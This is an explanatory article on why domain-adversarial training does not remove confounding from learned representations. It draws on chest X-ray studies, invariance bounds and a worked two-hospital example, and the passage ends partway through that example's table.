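# Why removing domain information does not remove confounding from learned representations

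## Domains, confounders and learned representations

Neural networks that classify images or texts often learn from data pooled across several sources, such as scans from different hospitals or photographs from different cameras. Data from each source has distinctive features, and a network that relies on them tends to do worse on data from anywhere else. Some methods therefore train the network to discard whatever reveals the source. In the best known of these, domain-adversarial training, a second network learns to guess the source from the representation the first computes, and the first learns to make those guesses fail. Even when this removes every clue to the source, the predictions can still depend on a confounder, a variable that affects both the input and the correct label. For example, how ill the patients are may affect both how a scan looks and the right diagnosis. The predictions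 then fail at a new site where that variable and the diagnosis are related differently.

### Encoder, classifier and domain

A classifying network has two parts. The encoder $f$ turns the input $x$, say a chest X-ray, into a vector of numbers $z = f(x)$, the representation. The classifier $g$, often a single layer, predicts the label $y$, say pneumonia or no pneumonia, from $z$ alone, so it can use only information that $z$ contains. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), the encoder turned a hip X-ray of 299 × 299 pixels into 2,048 numbers.

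Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, adjusts $f$ and $g$ together to make the average error on the pooled training examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g(f(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the true label. The formula doesn't include where an example came from or why a feature of the scan predicts the label, so training favours any feature that lowers the average penalty. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this problem, adds that ordinary training often learns the wrong feature even when a right one is available, because the wrong one is easier to learn or less noisy.

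A domain is a source or setting from which data were collected, such as one hospital, and the domain label identifies it. Developers usually test a network on new examples from the same domains as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data, which here usually means data from a domain not used in training. It can differ greatly from accuracy on the training domains, and it is the only one of the two that helps a hospital outside those domains decide whether to buy the software.

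A common explanation for the gap is a spurious correlation, which the survey defines as a correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task as intended. Its running example is a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds and learns to look for water in the background. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the intended task, so someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat would count the background as relevant and the plumage as spurious. Some spurious correlations exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time on water). Others arise only from how the data was assembled, as when every waterbird photograph happens to carry one photographer's signature.

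### The domain label, the confounder and its trace

"Confounder" comes from epidemiology, where researchers want to know the effect of an exposure on an outcome. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, confounding bias can arise when exposure and outcome share a common cause that nobody has controlled for. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* extends this to proxies for such a cause. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) gives a stricter definition, in which a confounder belongs to a set of variables that removes the confounding when researchers control for all of them, but not when they leave any one out. For a network that predicts labels from inputs, a working definition is a variable that affects both the input and the label, creating an association between them that can change in other settings. A confounder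 is recorded if the training data include its value for each example, and hidden otherwise.

Discussions of the subject often conflate the domain label, the confounder and the confounder's trace in the image. The domain label is a spreadsheet entry, such as the hospital a scan came from. The confounder is a fact about the patient or the patient's care, such as being in intensive care. The trace is the effect of that fact on the pixels, such as a breathing tube, the contrast of a portable scanner or the posture of someone who cannot stand up. A network that receives only pixels can access the confounder only through the trace. Deleting the hospital column or leaving the ward unrecorded therefore does not remove the confounding, because the trace remains in the pixels.

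Traces of the hospital can also be hard to find and even harder to remove. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify the hospital from a small square from the middle of a chest X-ray. With a square of 8 × 8 pixels, a network distinguished one pair of datasets from another pair with 99.6% accuracy and identified the correct dataset out of four 73% of the time.

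The domain label and the confounder sometimes coincide. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined an extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Developers of early COVID-19 detectors had taken all their positive scans from one collection and all their negative scans from another, so the source always predicted the diagnosis. More often the overlap is partial. For example, if the domain is the hospital and the confounder is the ward, the domain label only roughly predicts the confounder, because one hospital has several wards and many hospitals have the same kinds of ward.

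Researchers in domain generalisation, the field that tries to train models for unseen domains, often call any feature a confounder if its link to the label is unstable. The survey notes that most machine-learning research departs from the causal meaning of the word, and that some papers use it for the shortcut features themselves. Chest drains are one such feature. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so they appear in many scans with that label. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose network scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network was clearly relying on the drain. But the drain is a consequence of the disease, not a common cause of the disease and the image, so a method built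 to handle common causes may not handle it. The survey recommends calling such features "shortcuts" and keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning.

### Pneumonia detection at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) drew radiologists' attention to the problem with *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. They trained a standard image network on NIH scans, Mount Sinai scans or both, and held out the Indiana scans for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it.

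| Training data | AUC on NIH scans | AUC on Mount Sinai scans | AUC on both, mixed | AUC on Indiana scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on scans from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but no more than 0.805 on either hospital's scans alone. The combined figure is higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai scans carried the pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. In the combined set, most pairs of one scan with pneumonia and one without therefore come from different hospitals, and knowing the hospital is usually enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues checked this with a rule that ignored the image and scored each patient by the hospital's pneumonia rate, which reached an AUC of 0.861.

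A network trained only to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. It relied heavily on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but covering the token would have done little to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

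To isolate the effect of disease rates, they then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall but different splits between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the mixed test set and 0.732 at Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixed test set and was 0.641 at Indiana. The study firmly establishes that a difference in disease rates between hospitals can inflate a test score. It is weaker evidence that pooling hospitals does harm at a new one, because Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the natural data, too, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC at Indiana of the three.

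Zech and colleagues also could not say which factors the hospital was a proxy for. Most Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines on inpatient wards, while every Indiana patient was an outpatient. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports also counted a scan as positive if the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Within Mount Sinai, where all scans carry the same domain label, a network separated inpatient scans from emergency-department scans without a single error. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient scans and 32.8% in the emergency-department scans. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with their colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand.

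### What later studies found

Badgeley and colleagues looked for confounders among 19 facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures, including age, scanner model and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Their network detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When they picked test patients so that fracture was equally likely whatever the values of these variables, the AUC dropped to 0.52, about the level of guessing. But when they ran a similar check on another group's hip-fracture network, with fewer variables to match on, its AUC stayed at 0.99.

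Compton and colleagues tested pooled training data on a larger scale than Zech's study had. Using four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels, they compared training on one hospital with training on two, and measured accuracy in the worst-served of four groups (diseased and healthy patients at each hospital). Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of settings, even though that hospital was also one of the two in the test. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose for patients who would be classified correctly from their hospital alone and fell for the rest, as expected if the network was using the hospital to make its predictions. They also trained probes, which are new classifiers that test what can be read from a fixed representation. The probes told hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals that had supplied no training data, while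 the same representations gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease they had been trained to predict.

The pattern extends beyond X-rays. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) studied 13 datasets that also included heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge summaries. They found that tests on held-out data from the original source overstated performance by 20% on average. They also trained networks on images whose pixels had been put in random order, which should have prevented the networks from learning anything about anatomy. These networks still averaged an AUC of 0.73 on scrambled images from the original source, but only 0.52, close to chance, on scrambled images from elsewhere. Something in the distribution of brightness therefore predicted the diagnosis only at the original source.

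Good performance at an outside hospital does not prove that a model is free of confounding. The COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues trained lost half their performance on scans from new hospitals, and swapping the left–right markers between images shifted the predicted odds of disease. The networks also relied on differences in how patients were positioned, which carried over to the outside data, so part of the remaining performance may also have been spurious.

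The most recent test, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), reports more favorable results for networks trained on NIH scans and tested at Stanford and in Hanoi. On the findings each site shared with NIH, the convolutional network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The cut-off scores for calling a finding positive transferred poorly. At Stanford, the share of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases that the network caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The AUC results are also less reassuring because the outside sites had cleaner labels, which can hide a loss, and because a network trained at a single hospital has no differences between hospitals to exploit.

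### An invented example with two hospitals

Hospital, ward and disease are seldom cleanly separable in real datasets, so this example uses hypothetical scans with known counts. Suppose hospitals A and B supply 100 chest scans each, with 80 of A's scans and 20 of B's coming from intensive care. In both hospitals, 90% of intensive-care patients and 10% of other patients have the disease.

| Hospital | Ward | Scans | Diseased | Healthy |
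|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Intensive care | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| A | Other | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| B | Intensive care | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| B | Other | 80 | 8 | 72 |

At A, 72 + 2 = 74 of the 100 patients are diseased, and at B, 18 + 8 = 26. The equipment around the bed and the machine that takes the scan differ by ward, so the ward affects how the scan looks, but neither hospital records the ward in the data. The domain label is A or B, the hidden confounder is the ward, and the trace is the effect of intensive care on the image. Strictly, the ward is a proxy for how ill the patient is, which the wider definition allows. The rates are much further apart than the 41.1% and 32.8% at Mount Sinai, to make the arithmetic easier to follow, but the arrangement is realistic. *RoentMod*, a paper on synthetic chest X-rays, lists differences in image appearance and disease rate between intensive care and outpatients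 among the established causes of shortcut learning.

Using only the hospital to predict disease, with every patient at A classed as diseased and every patient at B as healthy, gives the right answer for 74% of patients. Using only the ward gives the right answer for 90% of patients at each hospital. Once the ward is known, the hospital adds no information, because an intensive-care patient has a 90% chance of disease at either one.

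At a third hospital, half the patients in each ward are diseased. Intensive care looks the same there as it does at A and B, so a network can recognise it just as easily. The ward rule is right for 50% of these patients, however many of them are in intensive care.

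## What domain-adversarial training removes

Domain-adversarial training began as a method for domain adaptation, in which a developer has labelled examples from a source domain but only unlabelled examples from the target domain, where the network will be used. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2016) drew on theory suggesting that predictions transfer well when they are based on features that look the same in both domains. Researchers have since applied the same training to several labelled domains at once, hoping that the representation will also work in a domain absent from the training data.

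### Training an encoder against a discriminator

The method adds a third network to the encoder $f$ and the classifier $g$. This network, the domain discriminator $h$, takes the representation $z$ and outputs a probability for each domain. Its loss is

$$L_d(f,h) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log h_{d_i}\big(f(x_i)\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the domain of example $i$ and $h_{d_i}$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to that domain. If $L_y(f,g)$ is the average penalty on the labels, as in ordinary training, the three networks together solve

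$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\max_{h}\;\Big[L_y(f,g)-\lambda\, L_d(f,h)\Big]$$

The discriminator maximizes the bracketed expression by minimizing $L_d$, that is, by identifying the domain as well as possible. The classifier affects only $L_y$. The encoder affects both terms, so it is trained to keep $z$ useful for predicting the label while making the discriminator's loss large. $\lambda$ controls how much label accuracy is traded for a larger discriminator loss. In domain adaptation, the unlabelled target examples contribute only to $L_d$.

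In each training step, the encoder computes $z$ for a batch of scans, the classifier predicts the diagnoses and the discriminator predicts the hospitals. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of each loss, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The classifier and the discriminator adjust their weights to lower their own losses, while the encoder has to lower the classifier's loss and raise the discriminator's. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) achieved both encoder goals in one pass by putting a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer passes $z$ forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back.

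Suppose one coordinate of $z$ tends to be higher for scans from hospital A, and raising it further for such a scan would lower the discriminator's loss. Ordinary training would raise it and make the hospitals easier to tell apart, but with the reversed gradient the encoder lowers it, which moves the representations of A's scans towards those of B's. As that difference shrinks, the discriminator learns to use another, and the encoder starts to remove that one.

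Ganin and colleagues write the gradient reversal layer (with $\lambda = 1$) as $R(z) = z$ and $dR/dz = -I$. They call the two equations incompatible, because a function that returns its input unchanged has the derivative $I$. Software can still use the first equation in the forward pass and the second in the backward pass. If training converges, it reaches a saddle point, where neither the discriminator nor the encoder and classifier together can improve while the other side stays fixed.

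### Why the ideal result is marginal invariance

Hold the encoder fixed and suppose the discriminator is as good as any function of $z$ could be. For each $z$ it then outputs the true probability of each domain given that $z$. Its average loss equals the conditional entropy $H(d \mid z)$, the uncertainty about the domain that remains once $z$ is known. Knowing $z$ cannot increase this uncertainty on average, so

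$$\min_h L_d(f,h) = H(d \mid z) \le H(d)$$

The lowest loss the discriminator can achieve is at most $H(d)$, the entropy of the domain label. For two equally common hospitals, $H(d)$ is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is the loss from answering "50% A, 50% B" for every scan. The lowest achievable loss equals $H(d)$ only if $z$ and the domain are independent. An encoder that makes this loss as large as possible therefore gives $z$ the same distribution in every domain, $p(z \mid A) = p(z \mid B)$, which is called marginal invariance.

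The argument requires a discriminator with unlimited capacity that reaches its optimum after every change to the encoder. It also considers only the domain term. At a finite $\lambda$, the encoder can reach a lower total loss by keeping some domain information if that information reduces the label loss by more than it increases the $\lambda$-weighted domain term.

The theory that motivated the method already contains a warning. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, set out its central inequality, which in simplified notation is

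$$e_T \le e_S + \tfrac{1}{2}D + J$$

Here $e_S$ and $e_T$ are a classifier's error rates on the source and the target. $D$ measures how differently classifiers of the chosen type can behave on the two domains, and it is zero if the domains look identical. $J$ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of that type could reach. Adversarial training reduces $D$ but cannot control $J$, which depends on target labels that the developer doesn't have. A change to the representation that reduces $D$ can also increase $J$.

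### Matching domains within each label

A class-conditional version asks for less. It requires $z$ to have the same distribution in every domain among examples with the same label:

$$p(z \mid y, A) = p(z \mid y, B) \quad \text{for each label } y$$

Li, Gong and colleagues pursued conditional invariance for unseen domains in *Domain generalization via conditional invariant representations* (2018). Adversarial training can pursue it by giving each label its own discriminator, trained only on examples with that label. The entropy argument then applies to each label separately. This version requires labels from every training domain, so it cannot be used for the problem that Ganin and colleagues started from.

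The chance level for these discriminators can differ from 50%. In the invented example with two hospitals, A supplies 74 of the 100 diseased patients, so a discriminator for diseased patients that always predicts A is right 74% of the time without using $z$.

Class-conditional invariance also lets the hospital show through the diagnosis. If $z$ separated diseased from healthy patients perfectly, anyone could guess A for the diseased and B for the healthy and be right 74% of the time. More generally, let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the shares of patients with the disease at each hospital. If class-conditional invariance holds, then

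$$p(z \mid A) - p(z \mid B) = (\pi_A - \pi_B)\big[p(z \mid y{=}1) - p(z \mid y{=}0)\big]$$

Marginal invariance requires the left side to be zero. If the disease rates differ between domains, the square bracket must also be zero, so $z$ contains no information about the disease. A useful representation can therefore have both forms of invariance only if the disease is equally common in every domain.

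### The cost when disease rates differ

A short derivation shows how much accuracy marginal invariance costs. Let $\hat{y}$ be a yes-or-no prediction computed from $z$ alone. Since $z$ has the same distribution at both hospitals, so does $\hat{y}$, and the network diagnoses the disease in the same share $q$ of patients at each. At hospital A, the number of missed cases minus the number of false alarms, as a share of patients, is $\pi_A - q$. The error rate is the sum of those two quantities, so it can't be smaller than the size of their difference:

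$$e_A \ge |\pi_A - q|, \qquad e_B \ge |\pi_B - q|$$

Adding these gives

$$e_A + e_B \ge |\pi_A - q| + |\pi_B - q| \ge |\pi_A - \pi_B|$$

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) credit this bound to McNamara and colleagues (2019) and Zhao and colleagues (2022). Zhao and colleagues also proved a related lower bound for domain adaptation in 2019, using a different measure of the distance between the label distributions.

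In the two-hospital example, $\pi_A$ is 0.74 and $\pi_B$ is 0.26. Under marginal invariance, the error rates at the two hospitals therefore sum to at least 0.48, so average accuracy across the hospitals cannot exceed 76%. The ward rule is more accurate than that, but it violates marginal invariance because it predicts disease for 80% of patients at A and 20% at B. Even a perfect diagnosis would violate it, because it would find disease in 74% of patients at A and 26% at B.

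Suppose the network could recognise every case but had to call half the patients diseased at each hospital. Out of every 100 patients seen at each hospital, it would have to miss 24 diseased patients at A and call 24 healthy ones diseased at B, which gives the 76% cap. To do this, the encoder has to recognise the hospital from the pixels and handle similar patients differently depending on where they are. The errors need not be split evenly between the hospitals. If the network called 74% of patients diseased everywhere, it could be perfect at A and wrong about 48% of patients at B.

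In Zech and colleagues' data, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. At these rates, the bound implies that a marginally invariant classifier can reach an average accuracy of at most 83.5%, with both hospitals weighted equally. A rule that calls every patient healthy averages 82.3%.

The bound also shows how $J$ can grow while $D$ shrinks. Under exact marginal invariance, $D$ is zero, but the error rates of any classifier that uses $z$ sum to at least $|\pi_A - \pi_B|$ across the two hospitals, so $J$ is at least that large. If the hospitals have the same disease rate, the bound is zero and this objection no longer applies.

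### Parikh and colleagues' experiments

Parikh and colleagues used real data to measure the harm from removing an attribute from a representation. The attribute was a demographic group, such as sex or race, and they wanted to know whether removing it makes predictions fairer. They used five tabular datasets and two diagnostic tasks on CheXpert chest X-rays. To widen the gap in label frequency between groups, they deleted half the positive examples from one group, which in the tabular data was the group that already had the lower rate.

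For most of the work they replaced the discriminator with normalizing flows, networks that can compute the distribution of $z$ in each group directly. They then trained several kinds of probe to recover the group from $z$ and reported the most successful one. The table gives its AUC and the AUC on the task.

| Dataset | Task AUC, ordinary | Task AUC, marginal | Task AUC, class-conditional | Probe AUC, ordinary | Probe AUC, marginal | Probe AUC, class-conditional |
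|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Taiwan credit (default) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| CheXpert (edema) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
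| CheXpert (enlarged heart) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The Dutch census data shows the largest loss. The task is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation, which after the deletions was true of 20% of the women and 62% of the men in the training data. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.90, marginal invariance 0.71 and class-conditional invariance 0.89. (The paper's seed-by-seed results give 0.86 or 0.87 for class-conditional invariance, still far above marginal invariance.) Accuracy fell from 82% to 64% under marginal invariance. With a 42-point gap between women and men, the bound allows an average accuracy of up to 79% across the two groups, so marginal invariance lost much more accuracy than the bound requires.

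Marginal invariance made the share of positive predictions nearly equal for women and men, but among people with the same label, the difference in error rates between the sexes grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Under class-conditional invariance, that difference was 0.03. Parikh and colleagues also loosened the bound to allow for incomplete removal and compared it with the summed error of the two groups in 2,040 evaluations. They found no violations.

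On the chest X-rays, enforcing marginal invariance lowered AUC by only 0.01. This is weak evidence that removing group information does little harm to performance on images, because the probes could still recover the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.62 or 0.64. Parikh and colleagues suspect that incomplete removal also explains some earlier reports of benefits, because mild pressure against encoding the group may improve a network in ways that full removal would not.

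They also examine what happens when label frequencies change after training. Suppose the disease becomes more common at one hospital, but diseased and healthy patients there each look as they did before. Class-conditional invariance still holds, because it only compares patients with the same label. Marginal invariance doesn't, because the mix of diseased and healthy patients behind $p(z \mid A)$ has changed. To test this, they trained on data with equal label frequencies across groups, then evaluated on data with a growing gap in those frequencies. For the marginal method, the difference between groups in the share of positive predictions rose from 0.02 to 0.19. For the class-conditional method, the difference in error rates changed little, from 0.05 to 0.03.

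Class-conditional invariance also has drawbacks. If diseased patients at one hospital are usually at a later stage than those at another, matching their distributions of $z$ means giving the same $z$ to patients with different severity. Class-conditional invariance also generally conflicts with calibration at each hospital. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk turn out to have the disease. Parikh and colleagues still see no reason to prefer marginal invariance when labels are available.

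The mathematics applies fully to domains because it requires only an attribute with two or more values and a prediction that depends on $z$ alone, so "hospital" can replace "sex" in every step. The experiments apply less well, because Parikh and colleagues created the large gaps in label frequency by deleting examples and evaluated on the same groups they had trained on. The loss of 0.19 on the Dutch data was therefore measured on groups seen in training, and it doesn't show whether marginal invariance would have helped on a group absent from training. The fairness criteria also matter less here, since a developer who removes hospital information from a representation usually wants accuracy at a new hospital, and equal error rates at the old ones are at most a means to that.

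### When removal can't be free

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They also write about demographic groups, and they define two things that one would want from removal. It is effective if ordinary training would have encoded information about the group and the new representation encodes none:

$$I_{\text{train}}(a;\, z_{\text{ordinary}}) > I_{\text{train}}(a;\, z_{\text{invariant}}) = 0$$

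Here $a$ is the group and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Removal is harmless if, on the test data, the new representation is as informative about the label as the whole input is:

$$I_{\text{test}}(y;\, z_{\text{invariant}}) = I_{\text{test}}(y;\, x)$$

Jones and Glocker prove that if the training and test data have the same distribution, removal can't discard features that ordinary training used to identify the group without making prediction worse. They divide an image's features into those that the disease causes and those that reveal the group, and they assume that ordinary training keeps exactly the features it needs to predict the label. Any group features it keeps must therefore improve prediction beyond what the disease features achieve alone. They would also improve prediction on test data from the same distribution,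 so discarding them does harm.

The assumption about ordinary training is the weak point because it describes an ideal learner with unlimited data. Real encoders keep a good deal of information they don't need, such as the differences between unseen hospitals that Compton and colleagues' probes detected. Removing such information can leave task performance nearly unchanged, even on familiar data. On the Taiwan credit data, class-conditional invariance reduced the best probe's AUC from 0.63 to 0.54 while the task AUC stayed at 0.75. The error bound for marginal invariance doesn't assume an ideal learner and applies to any network.

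The theorem affects how these methods should be tested. According to Jones and Glocker, it explains why several benchmark studies found no consistent advantage over ordinary training when they tested on data like the training data. Removing domain information can help if that information would otherwise mislead the network in the place where it is used. Held-out scans from the training hospitals can show how much performance is lost by removing it, but testing whether removal helps requires scans from somewhere else.

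### A discriminator at chance

Developers often take a discriminator that does no better than guessing as a sign that the domain information is gone. The entropy argument doesn't support this. A real discriminator's loss is never below $H(d \mid z)$, so

$$I(d;\, z) = H(d) - H(d \mid z) \ge H(d) - L_d$$

If the discriminator succeeds, $z$ must therefore contain at least a certain amount of domain information. If it performs at chance, the right side is zero, so the inequality gives only a lower bound of zero on the remaining information. The discriminator may miss what remains because it is too small or because it lags behind an encoder that changes at every step.

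A better check is to run a probe after adversarial training is over. Elazar and Goldberg did this in 2018 and recovered a substantial amount of the information that the training was supposed to have suppressed. Paul and colleagues found the same in 2026 with a network that estimates a mouse's age from the activity of its genes. They trained it to hide attributes of the sample, a category that includes tissue, strain and sequencing platform. The discriminator's loss behaved as expected during training, rising and levelling off when the adversarial term was active and falling sharply when they switched it off. Yet a logistic regression, one of the simplest probes, could still recover a considerable part of the attributes afterwards. Its accuracy usually fell as they increased the adversarial pressure, though not at every step.

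Paul and colleagues point to two likely causes. Their discriminator may have been too weak, and some of the attributes may be correlated with age. In the second case, a stronger discriminator would not solve the problem, because a representation that predicts age well has to contain some information about any attribute correlated with age.

A probe that pools patients with different diagnoses can also miss nearly all the domain information, even when the domain is easy to predict among patients with the same diagnosis. This happened on the Dutch data. Under marginal invariance, the best probe reached an AUC of only 0.52 across everyone but 0.79 among people with the same label, slightly above the 0.77 for ordinary training. The encoder had made the two sexes' representations similar overall by making them differ within each label, which the earlier equation requires when label frequencies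 differ.

A failed probe, like a failed discriminator, does not rule out that a better one would succeed. With flows, Parikh and colleagues could use the computed distributions to derive an upper bound on the accuracy of every possible probe. On the Dutch data, this bound was 51% with both sexes weighted equally. The bound's accuracy depends on how well the flow estimates the distribution of the original data, but adversarial training provides no comparable bound.

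### What the classifier uses

A successful probe shows that $z$ contains domain information, but the classifier may not use it. If the classifier separates diseased from healthy patients with a single linear layer, it uses only one weighted sum of the numbers in $z$, of which there may be 2,048. A probe can use any other combination of them.

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, turns this into an exact demonstration. Take a trained network, append the domain label to its representation, and extend the classifier so that it ignores the addition:

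$$z' = (f(x),\, d), \qquad g'(z, d) = g(z)$$

Sevetlidis added a domain label to the learned representation without changing any prediction, so accuracy stayed the same on any data. The experiment used two standard benchmarks for domain generalisation, PACS and OfficeHome, each of which shows the same kinds of object in several visual styles. The accuracy of a probe for the style rose from 94.9% to 100% on PACS and from 66.7% to 100% on OfficeHome, as expected, since the probe only had to read the added label. Two networks can therefore behave identically on every input and still get very different probe scores, so one cannot tell from a probe score alone whether the predictions depend on the domain.

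Sevetlidis compared networks trained by five ordinary methods on the waterbird task, choosing versions with similar overall accuracy. After ordinary training, a probe identified the background (land or water) with 88.7% accuracy, and the network's accuracy for the group of birds it classified worst was 59.0%. Passing the representation through a narrow layer reduced the probe's accuracy to 82.1%, but worst-group accuracy was 55.2%. Penalising the network when its representation changed under small alterations to the image gave 89.3% for the probe and 63.1% for the worst group. The worst-group figures varied by about 8 to 12 points between training runs, too much to establish which method is better, but they show no sign that hiding the background helped the worst group. Sevetlidis also tried an adversarial version, which did not consistently make the background harder to identify.

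Networks do sometimes use the information a probe can find. For eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, Jones and Glocker relabelled a quarter of the diseased patients in one demographic group as healthy, trained networks on the corrupted data, and tested them on correct labels. When a network trained to identify the group from the images had an AUC below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. When the group was easier to identify, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group and stayed roughly level for the other. The networks had apparently learned a separate rule for each group, which is only possible if they can tell the groups apart. Networks can likewise learn a separate rule for each hospital when hospitals label differently.

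Testing whether a classifier uses a feature requires changing the feature and observing the prediction, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the left–right markers. If training removed all information about the hospital from $z$, this test would be unnecessary for the hospital itself, because a classifier can't use information that $z$ doesn't contain. But the classifier could still use a confounder that is equally common at every hospital, since detecting it doesn't help the discriminator identify the hospital.

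## How a confounder survives when domain information is gone

A confounder can survive even if it is much more common at one hospital than at another. To see how, assume that domain-adversarial training has worked perfectly, so that $z$ has the same distribution at every hospital and no probe can beat chance. Real training usually leaves something behind, as Paul and colleagues found, and a failure at a new hospital could then come from the leftover domain information. Perfect removal excludes that explanation. The argument has four premises:

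1. The domain does not determine the confounder. Each hospital has patients in intensive care and patients elsewhere.
2. The confounder leaves a trace in the input that the encoder can detect.
3. In the training data, the trace helps to predict the label beyond what the rest of the input offers, so keeping it lowers the label loss.
4. The confounder and the label have a different relationship where the network will be used.

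At Mount Sinai, inpatient and emergency scans shared one domain label but differed in appearance and pneumonia rate, which makes the premises about training data plausible. The training data cannot show whether the relationship between appearance and pneumonia changes at another hospital, because that depends on the other hospital.

### An upper limit on what remains

Let $c$ be the confounder. If $z$ is independent of the domain $d$, then

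$$I(z;c)\;\le\; I(z;\,c,d)\;=\;I(z;d)+I(z;c\mid d)\;=\;I(z;c\mid d)\;\le\;H(c\mid d)$$

The information that $z$ contains about the confounder cannot exceed what it contains about the confounder and the domain together. By the chain rule, that total is the information $z$ contains about the domain, which is zero by assumption, plus the information it contains about the confounder among patients from the same domain. This second term is at most $H(c\mid d)$, the uncertainty about the confounder that remains once the domain is known.

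In the two-hospital example, 100 of the 200 patients are in intensive care, so the ward has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the hospital reduces this to 0.72 bits, because the split is 80 to 20 in one hospital and 20 to 80 in the other. Hiding the hospital perfectly is therefore guaranteed to remove only 0.28 bits of information about the ward.

The limit is zero only if the domain determines the confounder, as it would if A treated only intensive-care patients and B treated none. Removing domain information then removes the confounder as well. It can also remove the information needed for the task. In the early COVID-19 collections, the source determined the diagnosis, so a representation independent of the source would have been useless for diagnosis.

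An upper limit doesn't show that anything survives, though. A network that gave every scan the same $z$ would also satisfy it.

### A feature that hides the hospital and keeps the ward

Suppose the encoder computes a single yes-or-no feature. At A, it is "yes" for 50 of the 80 intensive-care scans and none of the others. At B, it is "yes" for all 20 intensive-care scans and 30 of the 80 others. Within each ward, the feature is unrelated to disease, so the disease rate among "yes" scans is the same as in the whole ward, 90% for intensive care and 10% for the others.

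| Hospital | Ward | Scans | "Yes" | Diseased among "yes" | Diseased among "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Intensive care | 80 | 50 | 45 | 27 |
| A | Other | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | Intensive care | 20 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| B | Other | 80 | 30 | 3 | 5 |

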